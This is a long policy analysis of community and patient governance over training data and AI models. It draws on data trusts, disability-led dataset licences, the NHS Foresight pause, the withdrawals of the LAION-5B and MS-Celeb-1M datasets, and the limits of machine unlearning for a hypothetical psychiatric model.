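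Isolating the data gives the consortium strong control over models, because developers have to bring their software to the data and ask before taking anything away. But the consortium would still need to check exported models, as any secure research environment must. Kimmich does not explain how the consortium pays for its work. A biobank has to maintain its freezers and computers even when no researcher is paying to use them.

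In a data cooperative, members pool their data and decide together how others may use it. *Govern the Model, Not Only the Data* (Perry, Boudiaf and colleagues, 2026) describes the TRANSFER Data Trust, which is a cooperative despite its name. It began in 2023, when an art gallery dissolved and returned its assets to its artists. Each studio keeps its own archive, linked to the others as a backup. Members vote every quarter on who looks after the system. A commission on sales supports the arrangement, and members share it out each year. Members can withdraw a work from the archive, but they have no equivalent right over a model trained on it.

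A data trust gives decisions about data to a trustee, who must act in the interests of the people the data came from. These people do not have to vote often, but the trustee may lack some of their legal powers. *Terms of Care* (Choksi, Huda and colleagues, 2026) notes that people cannot currently transfer certain GDPR rights to a trustee, including the right to have their data erased.

Serpentine, a London gallery, set up the Choral Data Trust with 15 British choirs for *The Call*, an exhibition by the artists Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst. The choirs recorded a dataset specifically for training AI. Serpentine appointed a data steward and worked out rules with legal advisers, and outside partners then trained models on the recordings. Perry and colleagues do not give the exhibition's budget or say who pays the steward after it closes.

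The choirs consented to the training, but they don't decide who may adapt the models, how the models circulate, or what happens to them after the exhibition. A hospital could make the same mistake by giving patients a careful process for approving the use of their notes but no say in whether the model's weights are released.

### Three disability organisations write their own licences

Choksi and colleagues tested a lighter arrangement, in which a community writes the licence for its own dataset. They worked with three organisations that represent people with visual impairments or dwarfism. Image generators often portray disabled people badly, so each organisation had collected 400 photographs that show its members as they want to be seen. The photographs came with descriptions and were meant for training and testing AI.

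The researchers first interviewed the project leader at each organisation for about 90 minutes. They asked how the organisation made decisions, handled members' data and dealt with conflict. All three leaders then attended a 90-minute webinar on copyright, licences and Hugging Face. Finally, each leader spent an hour filling in a worksheet with a researcher.

The worksheet offered two standard Creative Commons licences as a starting point. CC0 lets anyone do anything with the photographs. CC BY-SA requires users to credit the source and to release adapted versions on the same terms. All three leaders chose CC BY-SA, and each added different clauses on allowed uses, forbidden uses and the community's values.

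| Organisation | Allowed uses | Forbidden uses |
|---|---|---|
| A Kenyan group for people with visual impairments | Research, AI training, accessibility work and socially beneficial products | Changing the photographs, surveillance, defamation and pornography |
| A second organisation | Media, research, education and AI development, with commercial use under consideration | Surveillance, stigmatising content, discriminatory profiling and re-identification |
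| A group for people with dwarfism | Fair representation of disability and diversity | Use by the media or for-profit companies, any pharmaceutical use including medical research, and entertainment such as wrestling or circus acts |

The clauses reflect past harm. The Kenyan leader had seen people turn pictures of disabled people into jokes online, and many of her organisation's members are children. The dwarfism organisation has long refused requests to use its materials to market treatments, because its members do not wish to be "altered or changed". A standard licence would probably not have banned pharmaceutical research.

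Some of these clauses conflict with the underlying licence. CC BY-SA lets people adapt a work and use it commercially, but the Kenyan group forbids changes and the dwarfism group forbids use by companies. A company could point to the standard terms and claim it had permission. The Kenyan terms also contradict themselves, because they forbid changes but allow AI training, for which developers routinely crop and resize photographs. A lawyer would need to settle these contradictions before anyone relied on the licences.

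The leaders doubted that the terms would work. The Kenyan leader asked whether they were "just suggestions in the hope" that users would behave, and whether she or Hugging Face would have to monitor compliance. The leader of the dwarfism group took some comfort from the idea that people on Hugging Face already know about licences, but the licence audits described earlier suggest that many developers there pay little attention to them. The leaders also worried about how the terms would apply in other countries.

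This study shows that people without legal training can, with about four hours of interviews, teaching and help, turn a community's history into specific conditions. It also shows that three organisations given the same worksheet can want quite different things. It cannot show how common those wishes are, because the researchers spoke to only one leader from each organisation. The researchers also taught the webinar and ran the exercise themselves, which may have influenced the answers, and they did not study the licences in use. Each organisation had signed a paid contract that asked it to release its dataset openly, so the worksheet did not include the option of keeping the photographs private.

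### Who speaks for the community?

Members of a community can disagree, and those who decide for it may not represent everyone. The dwarfism organisation has an elected board that votes by majority, but its leader told Choksi and colleagues that families with a long history in the group "pull extra weight" and that seats on an important committee depend on personal connections. When the organisation expressed support for Black Lives Matter, members filed complaints against one another and some ended up on probation. Some members might welcome the medical research that the organisation's licence forbids.

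Language projects face similar disputes. *Towards Model as a Library* (2026), which proposes small speech tools for African languages, leaves open who decides what a word means and who settles disagreements about dialect. Unless a project assigns these decisions to someone, the programmer makes them by default. *From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems* (2026) reports that native speakers reviewed some of its data, and acknowledges that this was no substitute for governance by the community.

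Defenders of community control can reply that a university also makes choices that divide the community, and community members cannot vote the university out. This is a good reply for a tribe with an elected council, but a much weaker one for the 100,000 psychiatric patients, who may have nothing in common except a hospital. Seats on the hospital's committees may be more realistic for them. Even a legitimate council should not replace individual consent. If the tribe approves the psychiatric model, a member should still be able to keep her own notes out of it.

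### Unpaid work and missing languages

Community control takes time, and Perry and colleagues warn that unpaid work falls to whoever can afford to do it. The people with the most at stake may then have the least influence. The disability organisations were paid to take part in the research, but nobody has promised to pay them for enforcing their licences over the next ten years. Perry and colleagues suggest grants, subscriptions or a share of sales. The psychiatric patients have nothing to sell, so the hospitals would have to include a patients' council in the model's budget.

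Restrictions can also leave a community out of widely used tools. *OpenBibleTTS* (2026), a collection of speech data and models for languages with few digital resources, includes a language only if its recordings have an open licence that allows redistribution. The rule was reasonable for a project that wanted to share its results, but a community that restricts its recordings gets no speech model from the project. In medicine, a model trained without a tribe's records may work less well for that tribe's patients.

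Inclusion on poor terms also does harm. Gray and colleagues describe a fluent Navajo speaker who tested ChatGPT and found that it mispronounced real words and confidently invented others. They also mention an AI-generated book on Ojibwe verbs that appeared on Amazon. A language coordinator said the book would leave learners with mistakes to unlearn. Better data might have prevented some of these errors, so they are partly a reason to share data.

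Te Hiku built its own system, so it did not have to choose between having a poor tool, or none, and losing control of its recordings. Few other communities have a large archive and seven years of government funding, so most do face that choice. They know more than an outside developer about how either outcome would affect them, which is a good reason to let them decide.

### When someone copies the weights

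The hardest problem is that a community's authority over its data and models depends on controlling copies of them. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) applies to this problem the work of Elinor Ostrom, an economist who studied how people manage shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. She found that lasting arrangements tend to have eight features, including clear boundaries around the resource and its users, monitoring by people who answer to those users, and penalties that increase with the seriousness of the offence.

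A model behind a query service can have all three, while downloaded weights have none. The service lets the community respond to a violation with a warning, a suspension or a ban. Once the weights are downloaded, the community can't readily detect a copy on a stranger's laptop.

The comparison with fisheries is imperfect, since copying a model leaves the original intact. Garrido-Merchán replies that people still have to maintain, document and defend a shared digital resource, and that users who take without contributing can exhaust the people doing this work. He also treats the way a model is released as a means of governance, alongside licences and social norms.

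A community can keep its data on its own computers and still lose control of the model trained on it. In federated learning, each participant trains the model locally and sends only the changes in its weights to a coordinator, who combines them into one model. Ten tribal clinics could train a psychiatric model this way without sharing their notes. Perry and colleagues point out that the coordinator usually keeps the combined model, as Google does with its Gboard phone keyboard. Under that arrangement, the clinics would control their notes but have no say over a model that describes their patients.

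Perry and colleagues therefore want communities to govern the model as well as the data. Before training, the ten clinics would have to agree on who holds the weights, who may adapt them, who may use the model, and when to shut it down. They could run it as a query service on computers the tribes own, and test it for leaks before releasing any copy. But if a remote clinic has unreliable internet, they may have to give it a copy and trust it to keep the copy secure.

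## Participants and the public in decisions about release

Patients whose only connection is a hospital can still take part in decisions about a model, but usually only through a process the hospital sets up. The hospital chooses who takes part, what they read, and whether they can stop a release.

| Arrangement | Who takes part | What they see | Does their view bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seat on the access committee | A few patients or relatives | Each application, before the decision | As much as any other member's vote |
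| Public panel | Volunteers who meet regularly | Usually a plain-language summary of each project | Rarely |
| Citizens' jury | One or two dozen people picked to resemble the population | Evidence from witnesses over several days | No, the jury makes recommendations |
| Workshop | Whoever accepts the invitation | Talks and discussion, often in a single session | No |

Genomics England, the government-owned company that holds NHS patients' genomes for research, has a Participant Panel of people whose data, or whose relatives' data, it holds. Some panel members sit on the committee that reviews researchers' applications, so they can argue against a project before it is approved. Cases where such a member clearly changed the outcome are hard to find, partly because access committees tend to discuss applications in private.

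Organisers have mostly asked citizens' juries about sharing records, and their answers may not apply to trained models. A juror who is happy for researchers to read de-identified notes in a secure environment may object to a model that a company can download and keep. Another may prefer sharing the model, because nobody has to read the notes. To judge the psychiatric model, a jury would need to see how it performed against privacy attacks, hear who wanted it, and know that the hospitals could not take back the weights after release.

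Small groups can also miss the people most at risk. Suppose 1% of the psychiatric patients have histories so unusual that a model could easily expose them. The chance that a random group of 20 includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. The hospitals would need a random group of 299 for a 95% chance, so they should invite such patients deliberately.

### Foresight

Foresight uses a person's past diagnoses and hospital admissions to predict their likely next medical events, roughly as a chatbot predicts words. Researchers at King's College London developed it and tried an early version on records from two NHS trusts. In May 2025, King's College London's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* (2025) announced a national pilot, run with University College London, on the de-identified records of 57 million people in England. The records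 covered November 2018 to the end of 2023 and contained about 8 billion events, according to the researchers' slides, *UK AI 2025* (2025).

The team trained the model inside NHS England's Secure Data Environment, and both the model and its predictions were to stay there. Companies that supported the work could not see the records or the model, or influence the research questions.

King's College London gave hospital admissions and vaccination rates as examples of the data. The project's entry in a register kept by HDR UK, a national institute for health data research, also lists a collection of family doctors' (GP) records that the NHS gathered during the pandemic. Researchers could use that collection only for purposes related to COVID-19.

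NHS England had an agreement with a consortium of universities, led by a data science centre within HDR UK, to study COVID-19 and other health conditions. The centre approved projects under that agreement, and NHS England had not assessed Foresight as a separate application. According to the British Heart Foundation's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs*, members of the public took part in the centre's approval process, and one who had helped review and approve Foresight welcomed its focus on transparency.

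The doctors who had supplied the GP records learned of the project late. A joint IT committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners said it had not known that anyone was using the pandemic data to train an AI model. David Wrigley of the BMA said it was unclear whether the data sharing matched patients' expectations or the agreed procedures (Digital Health News, *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern*, 2025). The committee asked NHS England to pause the project and refer itself to the Information Commissioner, the data protection regulator.

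GPs had legal as well as professional reasons to object. Each practice is the data controller for its patients' records, so its partners decide how to share them and are responsible for the consequences (Ali, 2026, *Data sovereignty and stewardship*). Kamila Hawthorne, who chaired the Royal College, told Pulse that GPs wanted to be sure nobody was using the data beyond its scope (*NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns*).

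NHS England paused Foresight and had its data protection officer begin a review. It also defended the project, saying that approved researchers had worked inside the secure environment and that no results could leave until NHS staff had checked that they did not identify anyone. It added that a group representing the GP profession had reviewed the data sharing agreement.

The profession's group discussed the agreement in June 2020 and July 2021, but Foresight began in 2023, according to medConfidential. The doctors' representatives could therefore have reviewed the agreement without hearing about the model.

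NHS England's own advisers also found out late. *AGD minutes* (2025) show that its Advisory Group for Data received an update on Foresight on May 15, eight days after the public announcement. An NHS England representative on the group called this use of data novel and said staff were still working on how to govern such projects. On June 5 the group heard about the pause and about NHS England's instruction to the consortium to start no new projects under the agreement.

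### The complaint and the preprint

On July 6, medConfidential set out a complaint to the regulator in *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025). NHS England had promised to list projects in a public register, send them to its advisory group, and consult the GP profession when projects used GP data. According to medConfidential, Foresight and more than 100 other projects under the same agreement had gone through none of these steps.

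The complaint also disputes that the researchers had stripped personal information from the records. NHS England replaces names, addresses, birth dates and NHS numbers with a code, but the dates of medical events remain. The dates on which a woman gave birth to three children are almost certainly unique to her, so anyone who knew them and could search the data would find the rest of her history. The regulator's guidance treats such coded data as personal data.

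medConfidential accepted that the model was still locked inside the secure environment and that the project "could have been done safely". But it accused HDR UK of deliberately gaming the system. That is harder to establish, because an agreement that NHS England wrote for an emergency and never tightened could have produced the same result without anyone intending it.

The advisory group's *AGD minutes* (2025) for August show that NHS England gave it another update that month, verbally and in a confidential session. The team released a preprint in 2026. According to medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), the preprint contains no results from the national model because the researchers had not asked for any to be checked and exported before the pause. They have not submitted the project for approval since, and NHS England does not appear to have published its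 review.

The lack of results led medConfidential to ask what the researchers' publicity had been based on. Most of the King's announcement described what the model could do and cited published research on the earlier version, so it did not depend on exported results. But the British Heart Foundation said that including everyone in England would let the model make unbiased predictions for all groups. That claim needed results that outsiders could check. Having everyone's records does not guarantee unbiased predictions, since some people see doctors less often or receive worse diagnoses.

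### Why the secure environment did not settle the dispute

The doctors objected that nobody had asked them about a new use of the data. They did not accuse anyone of leaking records, so NHS England's description of its security could not resolve their objection. A secure environment can enforce a decision about who may use data and for what, but someone with the authority to make that decision must still do so.

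Suppose the psychiatric patients agree to let researchers study their notes in a secure environment to learn how lockdowns affected self-harm. The researchers later use the same notes to train a model that predicts almost any future diagnosis. The notes stay in the secure environment and no outsider sees the model, but the patients agreed to a narrower project. Some might have agreed to the larger one, but the researchers cannot know that without asking them.

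The Five Safes require the data's owners to approve each project. In *The Adolescent Health Study*, medConfidential argues that the Five Safes cannot protect against deliberate actions by those who control the data. Computers can block a download but cannot judge whether a general prediction model counts as COVID-19 research.

Security still mattered to the outcome. NHS England could stop the work because the model was on its own computers. If the team had posted the weights online in May 2025, a pause in June would have changed little.

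The GPs had good reason to insist on a review, because they were legally responsible for the records and had been promised one. But they could not fully speak for patients, who had not elected them to do so. No one surveyed the 57 million patients, and the GPs' committee delayed a model that many of them might want. Ali describes a proposal to move control over patient records from clinicians to politicians, which would leave GPs with less power to force a pause.

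### The Dementias Platform UK workshops

Dementias Platform UK, which gives researchers data for studying dementia, ran separate workshops for the public, researchers and the organisations that supply its data. It asked about training AI models in a secure environment and releasing them. Hotchkiss, Squires and colleagues report the results in *Perspectives & Recommendations on the Development of Safe AI in Sensitive Healthcare Data*.

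The public workshop included people of different ethnic backgrounds and a range of ages. They heard talks on how AI models work, what they can do for health care and what the risks are, discussed each talk, and filled in a survey throughout. 82% were happy for researchers to train a model on their own data inside a secure environment, but only 12% were happy for them to do so outside one. About 65% said they would give up some or all of their privacy for the benefit of society.

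These percentages come from very few people, as they match 14, two and 11 answers out of 17. The share who called AI in health care good rose from 18% at the start to 56% by the end, but those figures fit two people out of 11 and five out of nine, so the change could reflect who was still answering. The talks may also have persuaded people, and the organisers, who run a secure environment themselves, chose the speakers.

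The survey question also omits the hardest choice, which is whether a model trained on records inside a secure environment may leave it. Someone who accepts the training may still object to the export. The 82% figure is therefore evidence of support for training models in secure environments, but it is little evidence of whether people would accept a public download.

In the discussions, participants complained that consent forms had not mentioned AI and that nobody had updated them afterwards. They feared that companies or insurers would obtain their data and use it in ways they would never learn about. One person said social media might reveal more about people than their health records do, but that people at least control what they post.

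Another participant had a rare condition and worried that people like them would be easier to identify. An example in the report supports this concern. Someone who uses a man's sex, year of birth, marital status and postcode district to find him in de-identified data has an estimated 6% chance of identifying him correctly if he has never married, but a 93% chance if he is in a same-sex partnership.

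In the other workshops, most researchers did not know what privacy risks their own models posed. Data suppliers did not feel able to assess AI projects and relied on the environment's staff for guidance, but they were willing to release a model if it withstood simulated attacks. They were too easily reassured, since attack tests can miss a few highly exposed patients and do not address the public's fear of insurers.

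Hotchkiss and colleagues recommend exporting models as rarely as possible without holding back research. They consider three common reasons for wanting an export:

| Why researchers want to export a model | What they could do instead |
|---|---|
| To publish it so that others can check the work | Keep it in the secure environment and let other researchers apply to use it |
| To train or test it on data held elsewhere | Link the secure environments that hold the data |
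| To use it in clinics | Run it as a query service from inside the environment |

If none of these options works, the researchers should protect the model with privacy techniques, and the environment's staff should test it before it leaves. This advice fits what the public said better than a general preference for openness would. But it leaves a clinic dependent on the service staying online, and someone has to decide who may use a model that stays inside.

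The workshops clearly influenced the platform's planned procedures. According to its *Safeguarding Patient Privacy in AI Development* (2024), Dementias Platform UK intended to involve the public in decisions about AI projects and to have applicants provide a plain-language summary and an assessment of their model's risks. However, a promise to involve people is weaker than a rule that lets them refuse.

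### Does participation prevent harm?

Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) warn in *Participation Is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* that organisations can use participation to make a system look legitimate without giving people any power over it. They distinguish consultation, in which designers ask for people's views on a project, from participation as justice, which requires lasting relationships and a real share of power. They also argue that much participation is unpaid or unacknowledged work, such as labelling the data that models learn from.

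Involving the public in Foresight was worthwhile but not enough, because it did not answer the GPs' complaint. Public contributors reviewed the project and helped to approve it, apparently with some influence, and the researchers mentioned them when they announced it. But these few contributors could not give permission on behalf of the GPs who controlled the records, or of patients who had never heard of the project.

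General-purpose models make consultation harder because nobody can list their uses in advance. People can form a view on a tool that predicts which stroke patients will return to hospital much more easily than on a model like Foresight, which could predict thousands of different events for anyone in the country. *Participation in the age of foundation models*, which describes a "participatory ceiling" for such models, suggests that people in a field such as clinical care develop shared rules and oversight for all the applications built there. Patients could then help to decide, for example, that no application may predict mental illness for an employer, and they would not have to review the underlying model or every product.

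For the psychiatric model, the hospitals could ask their patients' council to approve each new kind of use as well as the original release. A council that had approved relapse prediction would then vote separately on predicting violence. This would work only if the model stayed behind a query service.

Studies that compare release decisions made with and without participants are hard to find, so the claim that participation prevents harm remains largely untested. The closest thing in the Foresight dispute is a second review of other projects. On June 12, 2025, the advisory group considered the last eight projects proposed under the same agreement, which were going through the consortium's own approval process or had already passed it. The *Advisory Group for Data (AGD)* minutes (2025) show that it supported four and did not support the other four. (According to medConfidential's complaint,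 the group rejected the majority.)

The group found enough of a connection with COVID-19 to support a study of heart disease and cancer screening in people with severe mental illness. It considered a study of hospital use in the last year of life too broad. Three NHS England staff and three independent members, one of them a lay adviser, took part in the meeting. They could only give advice.

This comparison cannot isolate the effect of public participation, because both processes included some. The advisory group also met after the doctors had objected, which gave its members good reason to be strict. The group clearly differed in being independent of the consortium and in having to decide whether each project fell within the purpose for which the NHS had collected the GP data. A patient on a panel that only considers whether research is worthwhile may never get to ask whether it fits that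 purpose.

Public members now attend meetings with some of the organisations in the dispute. Two new patient and public representatives joined an NHS England advisory group on data in February 2026 (NHS England, *Transformation Check and Challenge Group*, 2026). In June, members of a public panel on health data attended a steering group with the BMA, the Royal College and medConfidential (NHS England, *Steering group minutes June 2026*, 2026). This makes it less likely that one group will hear about a project long after another, provided someone brings the project to the meeting. When the advisory group reviewed the eight projects, it had to ask NHS England to find out whether any of them would use AI.

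## Withdrawing data and models after release

Patients who had no part in the decision to release a model may learn of it only afterwards, and some will want the hospitals to remove their records. The hospitals may also want to withdraw the whole model if they find a fault in it.

| Withdrawal | Who can order it | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| A participant leaves a study | The participant, though the study has to carry it out | Published results, trained models and other people's copies |
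| A dataset comes off a website | Its creator, the website or a court | Downloads and datasets made from it |
| A model comes off a platform | Its developer, the platform or a court | Copies on other platforms and private computers |
| Users delete their copies | Whoever has a contract with the users, or a regulator with power over them | Copies held by people who ignore the order or never receive it |

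Participants have limited rights to withdraw their data. Under the GDPR, withdrawing consent does not make earlier use of the data unlawful, and the right to erasure has an exception for research that erasure would seriously impair. Regulators can sometimes require a company to delete its models too, as the FTC did with Everalbum. NIH requires users of its data to delete models when their projects close.

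### Photographs that stayed in use

Some of the best evidence on takedowns comes from datasets of photographs of people. *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* (2020) reviewed 14 of these datasets, chosen because they were popular or had attracted criticism, and found that 11 were no longer available. In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) examined 946 papers that cited one of three datasets, or a derivative of one, to see whether researchers had stopped using such data.

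MS-Celeb-1M contained pictures from search engines showing about 100,000 people. Its creators described them as celebrities, but they included journalists and private individuals. DukeMTMC was video of students filmed on Duke University's campus without their consent. Their creators withdrew both datasets in April 2019. A third dataset, Labeled Faces in the Wild, stayed available.

Peng and his co-authors sampled about a fifth of the papers citing each withdrawn dataset. In papers published in 2020, they found 54 uses of MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives and 73 uses of DukeMTMC or its derivatives, which suggests more than 600 uses in total. Some of the papers probably reported experiments from before the withdrawal, and nobody knows how many more there would have been without it. The withdrawals may have reduced use, but they clearly did not end it.

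Most of this use was through derivatives. Peng and colleagues identified 41 derivatives of the three datasets. Of these, 21 made new applications possible and seven added labels, such as people's gender, race or "attractiveness". One derivative of DukeMTMC, designed to recognise the same person across different cameras, was much more popular than the original. Five derivatives of MS-Celeb-1M still offered its pictures after the withdrawal, and people could also get the original through a file-sharing service.

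MS-Celeb-1M's usage restrictions were lost more easily than its images. The licence allowed only non-commercial research and prohibited passing on the dataset or its derivatives, but the official copy of the licence disappeared with the website. Of 21 online repositories that offered models trained on the dataset, only three repeated the non-commercial limit. The other 18 used licences that allow commercial use.

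The creators also gave researchers little reason to stop using the withdrawn datasets. Microsoft told a journalist that it had removed MS-Celeb-1M "because the research challenge is over". One of DukeMTMC's creators apologised for breaking the university's ethics rules, but not on the dataset's official pages.

Peng and colleagues recommend that creators announce a withdrawal clearly, keep the licence and documentation online, and try to display the notice wherever copies or derivatives remain. Conferences could then require authors to check whether a dataset has been withdrawn. These proposals would work on careful researchers, the only people they are meant for. Keeping the documentation online also addresses a reasonable objection to takedowns, that outsiders need some record of a dataset to study the systems built on it. The hospitals could delete the psychiatric model and still keep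 a public page explaining what it was and why they withdrew it.

Notices get lost in other kinds of training data too. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) looked for 18,553 retracted health and biology papers in peS2o, a large collection of research papers for training language models, and found about 48% of them. For 79% of a sample of 145 papers, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction.

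### The withdrawal of LAION-5B

LAION-5B was an index of 5.8 billion links to online images, each with a caption. Developers used parts of it to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. In December 2023, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported that the index linked to many hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse. LAION, the German non-profit behind the index, took it down on December 19 and urged everyone who had a copy to delete or clean it.

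LAION could not check who complied. The index contained only links, so many developers had downloaded the images to their own computers. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* explains that it is hard to clean open datasets or stop their distribution when no central authority hosts the data.

The cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, appeared in August 2024. Child-protection organisations had given LAION digital fingerprints of known abuse images, which let it find matching links without opening them. LAION (2024) reports removing 2,236 links, which it regards as an upper limit on the links to known material because many no longer worked. It also removed links to private information about children that Human Rights Watch had reported.

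People who still had the old index could compare it with the new one and delete whatever was missing. A list of only the illegal links would have been a guide to abuse images, so LAION hid them among tens of millions of other links it removed at the same time. Other data owners could copy this approach. If the hospitals published a list of the patients who had left the psychiatric dataset, the list would reveal who had been a patient.

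The new version is behind a gate that asks users for their affiliation. LAION's procedure gave developers a practical way to clean their data but did not change the models they had already trained. Thiel praised the improvements and said the next step was to withdraw "tainted models", according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Even a model retrained on the cleaned index might be able to produce abuse images by combining what it learned from ordinary pictures of children and from adult pornography.

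The day before LAION's announcement, the company Runway removed an old version of Stable Diffusion from Hugging Face. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) identifies it as Stable Diffusion 1.5, which Stanford's researchers had called the most popular model for generating explicit images. Runway said it was retiring unmaintained models as planned.

Other users put Stable Diffusion v1.5 back on Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* describes its copy as a mirror of Runway's page, and Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1.5* describes its copy as an archival re-upload.

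The cleaned dataset can also make older models look safer than they are. Hugging Face's page for part of Re-LAION lists three versions of the Idefics model as trained on that data. Their developers last updated them in October 2023, ten months before the cleaned dataset existed. A developer who relied on that list could wrongly conclude that the models were trained only on cleaned data.

### Removed models that come back

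More recent measurements suggest that such copies are common. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) found 23,947 image models or model versions that developers advertised for uses that major model-sharing platforms restrict, mostly sexual images. Sixteen imitated particular social media creators, and the developers said they had trained these models on the creators' own posts.

Of the 8,318 models that the researchers found through CivArchive, a website that indexes copies, 997 (12%) had been removed from Civitai, the platform where they first appeared. This figure is not the share of removed models that survive, which can't be calculated without knowing how many models Civitai removed in total, including those that left no trace.

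CivArchive often links to files that other people have stored on Hugging Face. Wang and colleagues traced some of these files to 942 repositories, about 80% of which had a missing or empty model description. A visitor to a repository without a description would not learn there that another platform had banned the model.

Wang and colleagues want platforms to share the digital fingerprints of banned models so that each platform can recognise copies. That should catch exact copies, but converting a model to another format changes its fingerprint. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found that language models without safety restrictions were repackaged by users into compressed formats an average of 2.4 times each. One producer's 192 models had about 1,800 such copies. If the hospitals' weights became equally popular, removing the original page would leave most of the copies online.

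### Taking a patient out of a trained model

Deleting a patient's notes from the hospitals' files does not change the psychiatric model. The most reliable way to remove the notes' influence is to retrain the model without them. The hospitals would only have to repeat the fine-tuning, because they started from a public language model that was not trained on the notes. But the new version may give different answers about other patients, so clinicians would have to check it again before using it.

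The hospitals can reduce the work of retraining by planning for withdrawals before they train. They could divide the 100,000 patients at random into 20 groups of 5,000, train a separate model on each group, and average the models' predictions. When a patient leaves, they would have to retrain only her group's model, which takes about a twentieth of the work.

The saving shrinks if the hospitals process several withdrawals together. The chance that a particular group loses nobody when m patients leave is about 0.95ᵐ, so the average number of models to retrain is

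20 × (1 − 0.95ᵐ)

| Patients who leave | Average number of models to retrain | Share of the full work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 5% |
| 5 | 4.5 | 23% |
| 20 | 12.8 | 64% |
| 60 | 19.1 | 95% |

Each model also learns from only 5,000 patients, which could make it worse at recognising rare conditions. Averaging the models' outputs works well for a risk of relapse, which is a number, but not for a written summary. And the hospitals would have to run all 20 models to answer each question.

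Approximate unlearning takes less computation than retraining from scratch because it starts from the finished model. One method trains the model to become worse at predicting the patient's notes, while continuing to train it on other patients' notes to keep it useful. If this works, the model should behave like one that was never trained on her notes. Too little unlearning leaves some of her information in the weights, and too much damages what the model learned from everyone else's data.

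*Position* (2026) argues that researchers overuse the term "machine unlearning" for language models. Hospitals should not use it for a filter that stops a model from printing a patient's name, because her information would still be in the model's weights.

### Whether deleted information can be recovered

A model can appear to have unlearned information but still output it when prompted differently. *REBEL* (2026) tests for this with an automated search that repeatedly modifies prompts to recover the deleted information. The search recovered information from models treated with leading unlearning methods, and standard unlearning tests sometimes substantially underestimated how much was recoverable. Since the attack uses prompts, a query service would not necessarily prevent it.

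People who have the weights can also change the model, which can bring deleted information back. *REBEL* cites earlier research in which further training did this, even on harmless material. Compressing a model can also undo unlearning, because the changes to the weights may be too small to survive rounding. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.54, rounding to one decimal place makes it 0.5 either way. A user could therefore restore a patient's information by accident while compressing the model to fit on a laptop.

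Information can also come back indirectly. A model might refuse to state a patient's diagnosis but still reveal that she takes lithium, which would suggest bipolar disorder. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) is a benchmark for both recovery and this kind of multi-step reasoning.

Full retraining prevents all these kinds of recovery from the new model, but someone who also has the old model can compare the two. They can enter a patient's notes and see whether the old model is much more confident about them. Researchers use the same comparison to define memorisation, and the hospitals would have supplied both models themselves. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites research on extracting data after exact unlearning, and research suggesting that the privacy risks of unlearning are underestimated for minorities.

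The evidence is therefore strong enough to reject approximate unlearning as the only protection for psychiatric notes. Approximate unlearning may still be useful as a temporary measure on a query service until the hospitals can retrain the model.

### One patient leaves

Suppose a patient asks the hospitals to remove her notes after they have released the psychiatric model as a query service. The hospitals first have to find the notes. If they have de-identified the notes, they need a key that links her name to her records. Destroying the key would have protected her privacy but made it much harder for her to withdraw her notes.

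When a patient withdraws, the hospitals delete her notes from the training data and block questions that name her. At the end of the month they retrain the model without her and everyone else who has left, test it, and replace the old version. They then delete the old weights, including backups and any versions fine-tuned for particular clinics. Retraining on a schedule leaves her exposed for a few more weeks, but it avoids producing two models that differ by only one patient.

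She should also hear that the hospitals cannot recall saved answers or imitation models trained on those answers, and that an insurer with access to the new model could still use it to make predictions about her.

If the hospitals have released the weights instead, they can retrain the model in the same way but cannot replace the copies already downloaded. Suppose 2,000 people have downloaded it and each has a 99.9% chance of deleting the old version when asked. The chance that every copy disappears is 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 14%, even if nobody has passed the model on. A contract would let the hospitals demand written confirmation of deletion from each user, but UK Biobank, which has contracts and has sent takedown notices, still cannot account for all its old downloads.

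Publishing a corrected version may even increase the patient's risk, since anyone who kept the old weights could compare the two. The hospitals would have to weigh this against the benefit of moving honest users to a model trained without her notes. If they had trained the original with strong differential privacy for each patient, her notes would have had little effect on it, so both the comparison and the remaining copies would reveal less about her.

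Her request would have been much easier to fulfil before the release. The hospitals could tell patients about the planned release three months ahead, explain that nobody can recall downloaded weights, and train the final version only after the deadline for withdrawing has passed.

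## Measuring whether restricted release reduces harm

Suppose the hospitals offer the psychiatric model only through a query service, and five years pass without a reported leak. The restriction may have protected the patients. But the record would look the same if the model had never memorised much, or if nobody had noticed the leaks. To measure what the restriction achieved, the hospitals would have to know two quantities:

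harm prevented = harm if they had posted the weights − harm with the query service

Because the same model cannot be released both ways, evaluators can observe only the harm that occurs under restricted release, and only some of it. They have to estimate the harm open release would have caused from something comparable, such as a similar model that another hospital posted publicly. Restriction may prevent little harm even when open release would cause a lot. For example, if an insurer can easily buy other software that estimates callers' mental health, withholding a psychiatric model that does the same prevents little of that harm.

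### Marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) defines marginal risk as the extra risk from releasing a model openly, compared with what people can already do with closed models or older technology, and proposes six steps for assessing it. The table applies these steps to two threats that would arise if the hospitals posted the psychiatric model's weights.

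| Step | A stranger extracts a patient's history | An insurer scores its callers |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Someone prompts the model with details from an appointment reminder | An insurer runs the model on transcripts of calls |
| Existing risk | Gossip, or theft of the hospitals' records | Other software that estimates mental health |
| Existing defences | Hospital security and confidentiality law | Insurance and data protection law |
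| Risk that release adds | Possibly large, since nobody else has the notes | Small if rival software is as accurate |
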